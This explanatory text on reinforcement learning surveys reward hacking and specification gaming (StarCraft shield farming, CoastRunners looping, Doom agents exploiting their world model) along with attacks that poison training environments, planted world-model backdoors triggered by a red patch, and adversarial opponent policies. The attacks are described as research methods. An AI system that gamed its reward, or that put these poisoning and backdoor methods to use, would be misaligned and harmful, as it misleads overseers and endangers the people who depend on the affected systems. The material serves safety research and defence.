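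Feedback also has to come from someone who knows what happened. A customer whose parcel never arrives will complain whatever position the drone's receiver gives, so customer feedback can expose a false position. But a person using a health assistant may know how well they slept only from the wristband that also supplies the assistant's reward. If the assistant makes the wristband overstate their sleep, they may be pleased, and their positive feedback will then train the reward network to give more weight to the wristband's readings.

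## How can a reward be exploited when every reading is accurate?

The delivery drone that drops its parcel at take-off earns its extra reward from accurate readings, so adding position sensors, watermarks and protected channels wouldn't detect a problem. In state manipulation like this, the agent or an attacker brings about a state that the designers didn't have in mind when they wrote the reward.

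### Collecting the same reward again and again

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, is a widely used test of teamwork. A group of learning agents fights a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II against units that the game controls. Rewarding only wins would give untrained agents very little to learn from, so the default reward also gives points for damage and kills. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the weights, before scaling, as 10 for each kill and 200 for winning.

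Some enemy units have a shield that agents must drain before they can injure the unit itself. The shields of one faction, the Protoss, grow back. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents that could kill a Protoss unit would instead let its shield recover, drain it again, and repeat. The game recorded the damage correctly every time.

As an invented example, suppose a unit has 50 points of shield and 90 of health, each point of damage earns a reward of 1, and a kill earns a bonus of 10. Killing the unit without letting its shield recover earns 50 + 90 + 10 = 150. Draining the shield ten times earns 500, and agents that then kill the unit earn another 100.

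The comparison also depends on how long the shield takes to recover. If it takes 20 steps and γ = 0.99, draining it for ever has a discounted return of

50 / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 275,

which beats the 150 for an immediate kill. With γ = 0.9 the return is only about 57, and the kill is better. Short horizons favoured the drone's shortcuts, but here it takes a long horizon to make the exploit worthwhile. If killing this particular unit also wins the battle, the kill pays 350 and the agents should finish the fight even at γ = 0.99. The same reward formula can therefore be safe in one battle and exploitable in the next.

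The best-known case of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

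Dharna and colleagues suspect that the agent would not have learned this on a course with no lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without also studying the environment. They report a milder case from a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack. Because the game's score rewarded kills, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made little progress towards the amulet at the bottom.

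An agent can exploit a reward without repeating itself exactly. Another programmer in their collection rewarded an agent in the game Pokémon Red for reaching screens unlike any it had seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent stopped in the first town, near animated water and flowers, where the animation kept producing new screens. The programmer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

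OpenAI's post proposes three remedies for the boat: imitating human players, asking people to rate the agent's laps, and learning from many similar games what racing games usually reward. The first two would probably have worked, since most people try to finish a race and even a few ratings might have discouraged the circling. But both require human input. The third could teach the agent a wrong lesson, such as that driving off the road carries only a small penalty.

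### Charging for the way back

Another remedy, which needs no human judge, comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way to a distant goal.

Klassen's (2016) lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives the example of a bicycle moving along a row of positions. Each move earns −1, except the last, which reaches the goal and earns 100. To help the rider learn, a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the rider gains 1 by going forward and back. Without discounting, the rider can repeat this forever and earn more than the goal is worth. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for heading towards its goal but not penalised for heading away, and rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

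The solution is to charge 3 for each step back. Forward and back then costs 2 in total, exactly as it did before the designer intervened. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for each move from *s* to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

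The reason this works is visible when the additions along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T are summed with the usual discounting. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

With γ = 1, a path that returns to its starting state has Φ(s_T) = Φ(s₀), so the shaping reward over a full cycle is zero. With γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks toward zero over a long run, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this quantity because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. For γ = 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that the potential there be zero.

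For the StarCraft unit, the potential could be minus its remaining shield and health, which is −140 at the start and 0 once the unit is dead. With γ = 1, the agents gain 50 when they drain the shield and lose 50 when it recovers, so repeating this earns nothing. In total, they earn 150 for a kill, 140 from the potential and 10 from the bonus, no matter how many times they drained the shield first.

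The discount factor inside F matters. With γ = 0.99, an agent that merely stands and watches the unit collects 0.99 × (−140) + 140 = 1.4 per step. Over unlimited time, these rewards have a discounted total of 140, exactly what the potential gives for an immediate kill, so they give no reason to wait. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, notes that people sometimes leave the discount out of F. Then draining earns 50 now, while the penalty for a recovery 20 steps later is discounted to only about 41, so each cycle yields a small net gain again.

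Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another kind of bonus safely, but nobody can show that it is safe from the formula alone. In Parr's example, a robot footballer that gets a bonus for touching the ball vibrates against it and never shoots.

Shaping of this kind is safe partly because its effect is so limited. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials in its table of estimates. A good potential therefore works as a good first guess at future reward, while a bad one slows learning without changing which behavior is best. Even the gain in speed can be small. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*,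 a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with this method than with ordinary shaping, although the results depended much less on the size of the extra rewards.

### What shaping cannot repair

Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal behaviour for whatever reward the designer started with. In CoastRunners, the score didn't directly reward progress around the course. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets as a shaping reward that lacks the potential-based form. A designer could fix that by subtracting reward each time a target reappears, so that hitting the lagoon's targets over and over would gain nothing. But if the targets were the only source of reward, every way of driving would then be worth the same, so the designer would still have to add a reward for finishing.

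A wrong starting reward is worse than a missing one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face, instead of stacking it. The height reading was accurate, and there was no cycle for a potential to cancel. A potential based on the same height would have led to the same behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They note that designers easily miss one of these conditions.

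The drone's parcel is the same type of problem. A potential based on distance might teach the drone to fly to the goal sooner, but if the underlying reward ignores the parcel, then by the theorem, dropping it remains the best policy. A load sensor on the drone would fix this by adding the parcel to what the reward measures.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls a stand-in reward unhackable if a policy that earns more of it never earns less of the true reward. When an agent may choose from all policies, including those that mix actions at random, a stand-in is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does (as with potential-based shaping) or if one of the two rewards is constant. Useful exceptions exist when the agent can choose from only a limited set of policies. The result doesn't show that an agent will find the conflict between the two rewards,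 but Krakovna and colleagues expect better learning algorithms to find more such conflicts.

### Poisoning the training environment

An outside attacker can also manipulate the state. Suppose the company rewards its drone only for arriving sooner. The direct route is 100 m, or 20 seconds at 5 m/s, and a detour over a neighbouring field is 130 m, or 26 seconds. An attacker who wants the drone over that field installs fans along the direct route that blow against it. A headwind of 1.2 m/s slows the drone to 3.8 m/s, so the direct route now takes 26.3 seconds and the detour is faster.

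The drone learns to take the detour. Every position, time and reward it received was accurate, because the detour really was faster in the training environment. After training, the attacker can remove the fans, and the drone will keep flying over the field because its policy no longer changes.

This is environment poisoning. In general terms, the attacker has a target policy π† and looks for an altered transition function T̂, the rule for how the environment responds to actions, that solves

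minimise the distance between T̂ and T, subject to π† earning more under T̂ than any other policy.

Choosing how strong a headwind the fans should make is a small version of this problem. A headwind of 1.1 m/s would be too weak, while 3 m/s would work but be more likely to attract attention. In 2020, Amin Rakhsha and colleagues studied an attack of this kind in which the attacker changes the transition probabilities directly and the victim maximises its average reward on a task that never ends.

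Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, move to tasks with an end, and let the attacker respond as the victim learns. Their attacker is itself a reinforcement learner. At intervals it examines the victim's current policy π, adjusts the environment, and pays a cost that measures how far the victim's behaviour in the altered environment is from the target behaviour in the natural one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also served to define illusory attacks. Because the probability of the next state and action is a product, T̂ times π, the cost splits into two parts:

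cost = KL(T̂ ‖ T) + KL(π ‖ π†),

each averaged over the situations the victim encounters. The first part penalises changes to the environment, and the second penalises a victim that hasn't yet learned the target policy. The attacker minimises the discounted total over the whole of the victim's training.

In the experiments, the victim crosses a grid that represents hilly ground. The chance that a move succeeds depends on the relative height of the two cells, and the attacker can raise or lower the ground. By the end of training, the victim took the attacker's chosen action in 95% of the targeted cells, compared with 85% and 40% under two attacks that falsified rewards instead of changing the ground. On a second grid, where the attacker tried to draw the victim to a different goal from the one in its best plan, the figure was 94%.

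Some of these changes were large. On the second grid, one of them increased the probability that the victim would fail to move by 0.793, so a person watching would see an agent that usually stayed where it was. The attack minimises a total cost, but that doesn't guarantee that people would find the result inconspicuous.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

In the basic version of this attack, the attacker must know the victim's learning algorithm and current policy. Xu and colleagues relax both requirements. They expect an altered environment to mislead many kinds of learner, because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm mostly affects how quickly the agent finds it. The attacker therefore practises on a stand-in whose algorithm it knows, then applies the learned attack to the real victim. Across three standard algorithms, every combination of stand-in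 and victim exceeded an 80% success rate within 3,000 steps. In another test, the attacker also couldn't see the victim's policy and had to infer it from the victim's movements. It eventually did as well, but took longer.

That attacker still had an exact model of the environment. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, drop this assumption too. Their attacker needs control of some physical quantity, such as ground height or wind, and a view of what the victim does. A neural network compresses each observed journey into a short list of numbers, *z*, and learns to do so by predicting the victim's next action and the environment's next state. The attacker also has examples of the journeys it wants, which the network turns into z†. The cost becomes

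(1 − ω)(1 − cosine similarity of z and z†) + ω(size of the change to the environment),

where ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about leaving things as they were.

On the hilly grid, this attack did about as well as the better-informed one. With ω = 0, its changes to the ground amounted to 54% of the adjustable quantities by the time it fully succeeded. Raising ω to 0.5 reduced this only to 40%, and the attacker then needed 800 practice rounds to learn its strategy, compared with 300 at ω = 0.1.

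The second test used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. The attacker tried to teach it to hover beside the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead, by changing the wind once every 80 training flights. The attack succeeded within two changes against DQN and three against PPO, both common deep-learning algorithms, and took ten against a simpler algorithm. The DQN and PPO agents still hovered when later tested in the unaltered environment.

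The evidence has two weak points. First, success meant a similarity above 90% between *z* and z†, so the researchers scored the attack with the attacker's own network, although they also plotted 500 journeys of each kind and found that the two sets overlapped. Second, they assume that the victim never detects anything wrong and keeps learning as usual. Some existing methods let an agent detect that conditions such as friction have changed, but according to Xu and colleagues, these mostly do not account for deliberate changes.

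The attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's computer or touch its sensors. But it does have to practise on a stand-in for hundreds of rounds, which takes about 23 hours of computing for the hilly grid, and then adjust the real training environment repeatedly. Few people can control the weather over a test field, but a company's own staff, or a supplier who runs its training hall, would find it easier to change the training conditions. For the drone, an anemometer would probably expose the fans if somebody compared the wind in training with the wind on the real route.

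### Beating a finished policy by lying on the ground

Even after training, when a policy may no longer be learning, an attacker can still arrange a situation that it handles badly. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, reports experiments with simulated human-shaped robots in three two-player games: a kicker faces a goalkeeper, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and two sumo wrestlers try to knock each other out of a ring.

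The victims came from earlier work at OpenAI and had learned by self-play, in which an agent competes against versions of itself. Gleave and his colleagues froze each victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it, using the same learning algorithm and rewarding the opponent for winning. The opponents had no access to the victims' sensors and could only move their own bodies. They trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victims had, and reliably beat most of them.

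The new opponent won without playing well. As goalkeeper and as blocker, it lay on the ground and flailed, never standing up or touching the victim, and the victim stumbled or kicked badly. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring.

The opponent might have found a physical trick, or the sight of it alone might have disrupted the victim's policy. To find out which, the researchers masked the victim by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. Masked victims did worse against normal opponents, as expected, but far better than before against the flailing ones. So the flailing opponents had been winning through what the victims saw. The observations were accurate, but they showed postures that self-play had rarely or never produced, and the policy responded with poor actions.

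Zhang and colleagues had to alter the numbers reaching a policy to get a comparable effect. This attack doesn't require access to those numbers, since a passer-by can carry it out by standing in an odd posture in front of a car's camera.

Permanent masking would not solve the problem, because the victim needs to see normal opponents. The researchers instead trained the victim for another 20 million steps, with half of the games against the adversarial opponent that had beaten it and half against a normal one. The victim learned to withstand the adversarial opponent and lost only a little of its ordinary skill. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found another opponent that could beat it. This one won by physically tripping the victim, which Gleave takes as a sign that the new policy is meaningfully more robust.

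In theory, no such opponent exists for a policy that plays a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by deviating. Self-play approximates an equilibrium but doesn't always reach one. It relies on the assumption that a policy that beats a strong player will also beat a weak one. The flailing opponents break that assumption, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no move beats all the others. Gleave suggests repeating the extra training over many rounds, or training against a wide population of opponents from the start.

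He also recommends attacking any safety-critical policy this way before anyone relies on it. The victims had done well against normal and random opponents, and a person choosing difficult test cases by hand probably wouldn't have thought of a goalkeeper lying on the floor. A successful attack shows that the policy is at least that vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too short.

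## Why do agents exploit errors in a learned world model?

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment responds to actions, and it becomes unreliable in situations unlike those in its training data. An agent that searches the model for high reward is likely to find such situations by itself. The kicker in Gleave's example also failed in an unfamiliar situation, but there an opponent created it, when the flailing goalkeeper adopted postures that self-play had rarely produced.

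### Training and using a world model

Each entry in the delivery drone's flight records contains a state, a command, the next state and the reward. Engineers train the world model to minimize the total squared difference between its predictions and the recorded next states. If the observations are images, another network usually compresses each one into a short list of numbers, called its latent state, and the model predicts how this list changes. Engineers can then feed each prediction back in as the next input to produce a rollout, which is an imagined flight of any length.

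*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main uses of a learned world model. The first is planning. A planner draws a batch of random command sequences, computes a rollout for each, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, draws similar sequences, and repeats this several times. The drone carries out only the first command of the best sequence, then takes a new reading and plans again. The second use is imagination training, in which a policy is trained on rollouts.

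The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that model errors affect planning and imagination training differently. A wrong prediction during planning affects the choice of the next action, while one during imagination training affects the policy itself and its estimates of future reward. A planner also gets a new sensor reading after every step, whereas a policy trained in imagination may practise a mistake thousands of times before it is used in the real environment.

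Engineers usually train the world model for a different purpose from the one it later serves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that Dreamer, a family of agents trained on experience simulated by a learned model, fits that model to the recorded data rather than to the decisions that depend on the model. If only one recorded flight in a thousand contains a steep dive, a model that gets dives completely wrong will still have a low average error.

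### The Doom agent

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported the first well-known case of an agent exploiting such errors. The agent had to survive in a room in the video game Doom while monsters on the far side shot fireballs at it. Its reward was the number of time steps it stayed alive, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counted as solved if the agent survived for more than 750 time steps on average.

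The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the agent acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained the policy, a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers, using only the second network's predictions. The policy played the real game only after training.

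In early experiments, the policy learned to move so that the predicted monsters never fired a shot during some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving, which is impossible in the real game. The world model had learned which frames tend to follow which, but its training did not guarantee that a fireball would continue to exist.

Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the policy found this so easily because its inputs included the predicting network's internal activity as well as the current frame. They compare seeing that activity to a player having access to the game engine's memory.

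The network predicts a range of possible next frames and picks one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
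| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have survived in the model, so training could not distinguish good policies from bad ones, and the trained policy did no better in the real game than acting at random. This was more a failure of the model than an exploit by the policy. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation because they depended on how the agent moved. Higher temperatures made such exploits less reliable, and at a temperature of 1.15 the policy survived longer in the real game than in the model.

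### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a model's errors in predicting return average zero across plans. A plan chosen at random then has an expected error of zero, but a planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates it.

The overestimate grows with the number of plans compared. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, used TD-MPC2, a planner that compares 512 candidate rollouts. If 512 plans had the same real return, and the model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the winning plan's predicted return would be too high by about three times the typical error. Real plans differ in quality and their errors are related, so the true figure will vary, but searching harder for a high prediction still makes the planner more likely to choose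 an overestimated plan. Underestimates are harder to notice, because the planner passes over the good plan and never collects the data that would correct the error.

Random reward noise is much less of a problem than a fixed error in the world model. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a basic policy-gradient method, reward noise that averages zero leaves the policy's updates correct on average. It only makes them more variable, and more rollouts reduce the extra variation. A fixed error doesn't average out, because the same imagined behavior earns the same false reward every time.

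If the drone's model predicts 30 m of progress from each one-second dive, repeated dives have a predicted discounted return of about 97.8 at γ = 0.99, compared with 90.1 for an ordinary delivery. The real drone would crash near its launch pad and receive almost no reward.

Errors also compound over a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, its predicted distribution of states may share as little as 90% of its probability with the real one after 10 steps, and as little as 37% after 100. *Rollback* (2026) found that, on real robot recordings, one world model's image error almost doubled between the first and last quarters of a rollout.

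As the policy improves, it also visits states that are less like those in the training data. The Doom network was trained on recordings of an agent that acted at random, so its data included little skilled play. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), notes that a fixed model fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. The model's accuracy on the original recordings may therefore be a poor measure of its accuracy for the policy trained in it.

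*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) measures this in a battle game with ten heroes. The world model was well calibrated on its own training data, but on the games the policy played, it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as happened. The policy was learning to stop fighting. In real games its kills, deaths and wins all fell, but no measurement inside the model showed the decline.

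### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, asks when an imperfect model can avoid this problem altogether. Its definition concerns the order in which a model ranks policies, not the accuracy of its predictions. Let J_real(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π in the real environment, and J_model(π) its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

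J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

The ordinary delivery and the dive are such a pair, because the model favours the dive and reality favours the delivery.

A model with large errors can still rank policies correctly, as it would if it underestimated every policy's return by half. The paper calls two transition functions equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and calls one trivial if every policy earns the same return under it. The Doom model at the lowest temperature was close to trivial.

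The main theorem states that if the set of available policies contains an open set, and two transition functions are neither trivial nor equivalent, then some pair of policies has a reversed ranking. In a finite environment, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. An open set contains some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to its own.

The theorem's conclusion is stronger than its assumption that the rankings differ. Rankings can differ without a reversal, as when one model ranks A above B and the other rates them equally. The theorem shows that on an open set, the two models must rank at least one pair in opposite orders.

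### Two slopes

The reason is geometric. Suppose we can adjust two of the drone's probabilities: *x*, the chance that it flies at full speed in the open, and *y*, the chance that it slows down near walls. Near the current policy, the real return rises by 3 for each unit of *x* and by 1 for each unit of *y*, while the return predicted by the model rises by 2 and 1. The model correctly predicts that increasing either would help, but it underestimates the benefit of speed.

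If we now raise *x* by 0.02 and lower *y* by 0.05, the real return changes by 0.06 − 0.05 = +0.01 and the predicted return by 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. The new policy is better than the old one, but the model predicts that it is worse.

In general, each return has a gradient, the direction in which changing the policy increases it fastest. Unless the two gradients point in the same direction, some small change increases one return and decreases the other. A model can avoid such reversals only if the gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the open set. Because the returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, the researchers can prove that if this holds throughout a small region, the two returns rank all policies the same way.

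The result still holds if the agent may choose only among policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, or only among nearly deterministic policies.

Under mild conditions, an earlier theorem guarantees that a reward has a useful unhackable stand-in for any finite list of policies. The researchers show that no such guarantee exists for models. Their counterexample has three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so no alternative ranking is possible, which also makes the counterexample harmless in itself. The researchers leave open which finite lists are safe.

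### Model errors and reward errors

The definition adapts the earlier one for reward hacking by replacing the two reward functions with two transition functions. The researchers prove that every reversal caused by a model error can also arise from a reward error.

The proof uses counts of how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real environment, with later visits given less weight. A policy's return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards. For a reversed pair, define a new reward R′ as the counts for π′ minus the counts for π. Under R′, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences between the counts, which must be positive, whereas π has the higher return in the real environment under the original reward. For the drone, R′ would reward whatever the diving policy does more often and penalise whatever the delivering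 policy does more often.

Reward hacking can occur even with a perfect world model. Suppose one reward function gives the drone 1 whenever it sends a low-power command, and another gives it 1 whenever it sends a high-power command. These functions rank "always low" and "always high" in opposite orders, so a drone that optimizes one will do badly on the other. Model errors can't reverse either ranking, because the return depends only on the commands and not on where they take the drone.

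### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

A reversal worth 0.01 is unlikely to matter, so the paper also considers a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. Whether this can happen depends on how large the model's error on a single policy can be.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits that error. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the model's rewards are correct. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces when it predicts the next state, over all states and actions. The original lemma then limits the error in a policy's return to

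γδ / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, this is 198, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof lets the model misplace another δ of probability at each step without limit, until the total is more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions overlap. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after *t* steps. The rest can change the reward by at most 1 per step, so the error is at most

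B = Σₜ γᵗ [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For the same numbers, B is about 66.

In a reversed pair, the model must underestimate the better policy, overestimate the worse one, or both. The real and predicted margins together equal the sum of these two misjudgements, which is at most 2B, so the margins can't both exceed B. Setting B = ε and solving for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) gives the paper's safe horizon:

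H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the effective horizon is no longer than H steps, no pair of policies has a reversal larger than the tolerance ε. For the drone, ε = 1 is worth one second at the goal. With this tolerance, the safe horizon H is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001, so reducing the model's error by a factor of 100 extends the horizon only about ninefold. The drone with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, so it would need the more accurate model.

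The formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a drone earns 1 per second while flying and nothing after a crash. Route A is safe, and route B carries a 1% risk of a crash each second. If the model assigns that risk to A instead, its prediction for each second is off by only 1 percentage point, but an agent that follows the model will choose B. With γ = 0.99, the safe route has a return of 100 and the risky one about 50, so the agent loses nearly 50. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and about 9.2, so the same mistake loses only about 0.8.

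"Safe" has a limited meaning here. A model might rank the worse policy slightly higher when the other policy is actually better by more than ε, and this wouldn't count as an ε-exploitation. Lobel and Parr's analysis covers this case by showing that an agent that follows the model's best policy loses at most 2B compared with the best real policy. Within the safe horizon, the guaranteed limit on the loss is therefore 2ε, not ε.

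### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a learner will find it. Training may never produce either policy, or may pass through both on the way to something better. Reversals can also be tiny, as in the example of the two slopes, and the paper acknowledges that small, rare ones are unlikely to matter for safety.

Its examples show that the size of a model's error only loosely determines the size of the reversal. The environment has three states and γ = 0.9, so no return can exceed 10. One false model with δ = 0.81 produced a largest reversal of 0.66, while another with δ = 0.64 produced one of 4.35. A third, with δ = 0.14, produced none among the policies compared. The guaranteed limits on the reversal for these models were 8.79, 8.52 and 5.58, respectively.

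The safe horizon is especially pessimistic because δ is the worst error over all states and actions. If a model is perfect except for one manoeuvre whose outcome it gets completely wrong, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps, even if no sensible policy would attempt the manoeuvre. δ also does not depend on how far the predicted state is from the correct one. On a map with 1 cm squares, a model that always predicts the square next to the correct one has δ = 1, although the drone could probably deliver parcels with it. Timor and colleagues' bound suits such cases better because it depends on how sharply the model's predictions, the rewards and the policy's actions respond to small changes.

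The theorems also assume a finite number of states and an agent that observes them fully. Doom's predicted frames vary continuously, and the drone sees only sensor readings. The condition that the possible policies form an open set is hard to meet strictly. The Doom agent doesn't meet it, because a formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers can't change its behaviour independently in each of a vast number of situations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Doom agent, the best-known case of model exploitation.

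Experiments are needed to measure how much harm model errors cause, and for a fixed policy the harm may be slight. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the gap between real and imagined costs equals a sum of the model's errors along the states the real system visits, so errors of opposite sign cancel. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task, in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step probably helped, and cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

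The harm can also be large when the prediction error is modest. Hu and colleagues searched for models that were close to the truth but caused the planner to choose poor actions. In a simulated humanoid walking task, the normal model's predictions were off by about 9% on average, and the planner scored 868. With the worst model they report, the error was about 17% and the planner scored 307.

### Can an attacker plant the errors?

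Hu and colleagues installed that model directly, which few attackers could do. In their main experiment, they tested whether an attacker could produce a similar effect by editing the data. The victim has a model trained on a million clean records and updates it with 5,000 new ones. The attacker may change the recorded next state in up to 10% of the new records, but not the actions or rewards.

The attacker first finds a harmful model like the one above, then selects the records that fit it worst and alters them so that ordinary training pushes the victim's model towards the harmful one. The attacker keeps each alteration about as large as the model's usual prediction error. Across 12 simulated tasks, this reduced the planner's return by 4% to 25%. In two of the tasks, random alterations did more damage. A detector that accumulates evidence of unusual prediction errors barely beat chance in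 the two tasks for which the researchers report results at the main setting.

This attacker knew the victim's full network and edited compressed latent states rather than raw sensor data. A preliminary test in which the attacker knew less and edited raw observations also gave some evidence of an effect. The attack aimed only to make the planner perform worse, not to make it do anything specific.

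Riaño and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to induce a specific action and never touches the victim's data. The attacker publishes a ready-made world model, and the victim downloads it and trains a policy in it. Suppose the attacker wants a drone to descend whenever its camera sees a red patch. The tampered model converts any image containing the patch into one particular latent state, which the attacker chose because ordinary policies also visit it in training. The model predicts that descending from this state keeps the drone in it, while any other command leads to a bad state the drone can't leave.

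The victim's policy never sees the patch in training. But when it visits the chosen latent state in imagination, it learns from the error the attacker supplied that descending is the only safe command. In service, the patch produces the same latent state and the policy descends.

In the strongest settings, the trigger controlled the action at every step where it appeared, while success on normal tasks stayed at about 75% or higher. A different version of the attack worked against planners. Both versions depend on the type of controller the victim uses, and the researchers tested them only in simulation, not with a printed patch in front of a real camera.

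*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes related attacks that target robot policies by manipulating the world model through images alone. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) points out that a single compromised model can also generate many false training examples, which can corrupt policies that were never exposed to the original attack.

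## Which methods limit the exploitation of world-model errors?

An imperfect world model can rank policies in the wrong order, so engineers who train a policy in one try to limit how much the policy can gain from the model's errors. Methods from 2019 and 2020 keep the policy away from predictions that are likely to be wrong. Some newer methods also correct the model after a policy has exploited it.

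### Short rollouts from real states

Errors compound over a long rollout, so one remedy is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used version called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens. The software then picks stored states at random and runs the current policy from each one for only a few steps inside the world model. The delivery drone could still learn its whole 20-second route this way, because some rollouts would start at the launch pad and others near the goal. Once the model is good enough, imagined training steps often outnumber real ones by a factor of 5 to 20, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

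To decide how long the rollouts should be, Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how far the real return can fall below the return that the rollouts suggest. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the model's error in the states that the current policy visits, as a share of misplaced probability. For rollouts of *k* steps and rewards of at most r_max, the limit simplifies to

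[2r_max / (1 − γ)] × [γᵏε_π / (1 − γ) + kε_m].

As *k* grows, the first term in the second bracket shrinks because more of the training data reflects what the current policy does, while the second term grows because the model has more steps in which to make errors. Adding one more step lowers the total only while γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m.

Janner and colleagues first assumed that the model's error under a new policy is its original error plus 2ε_π. This sum is always more than ε_π, so the best rollout length was zero and the world model was useless. They then measured the error, which grew more slowly with changes in the policy when the model had more training data. If ε_π is 0.1 and ε_m is 0.095, the best length at γ = 0.99 is six steps. With rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100, but the limit at that length is about 2,000. The formula therefore explains why short rollouts can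 help, but it doesn't guarantee useful performance.

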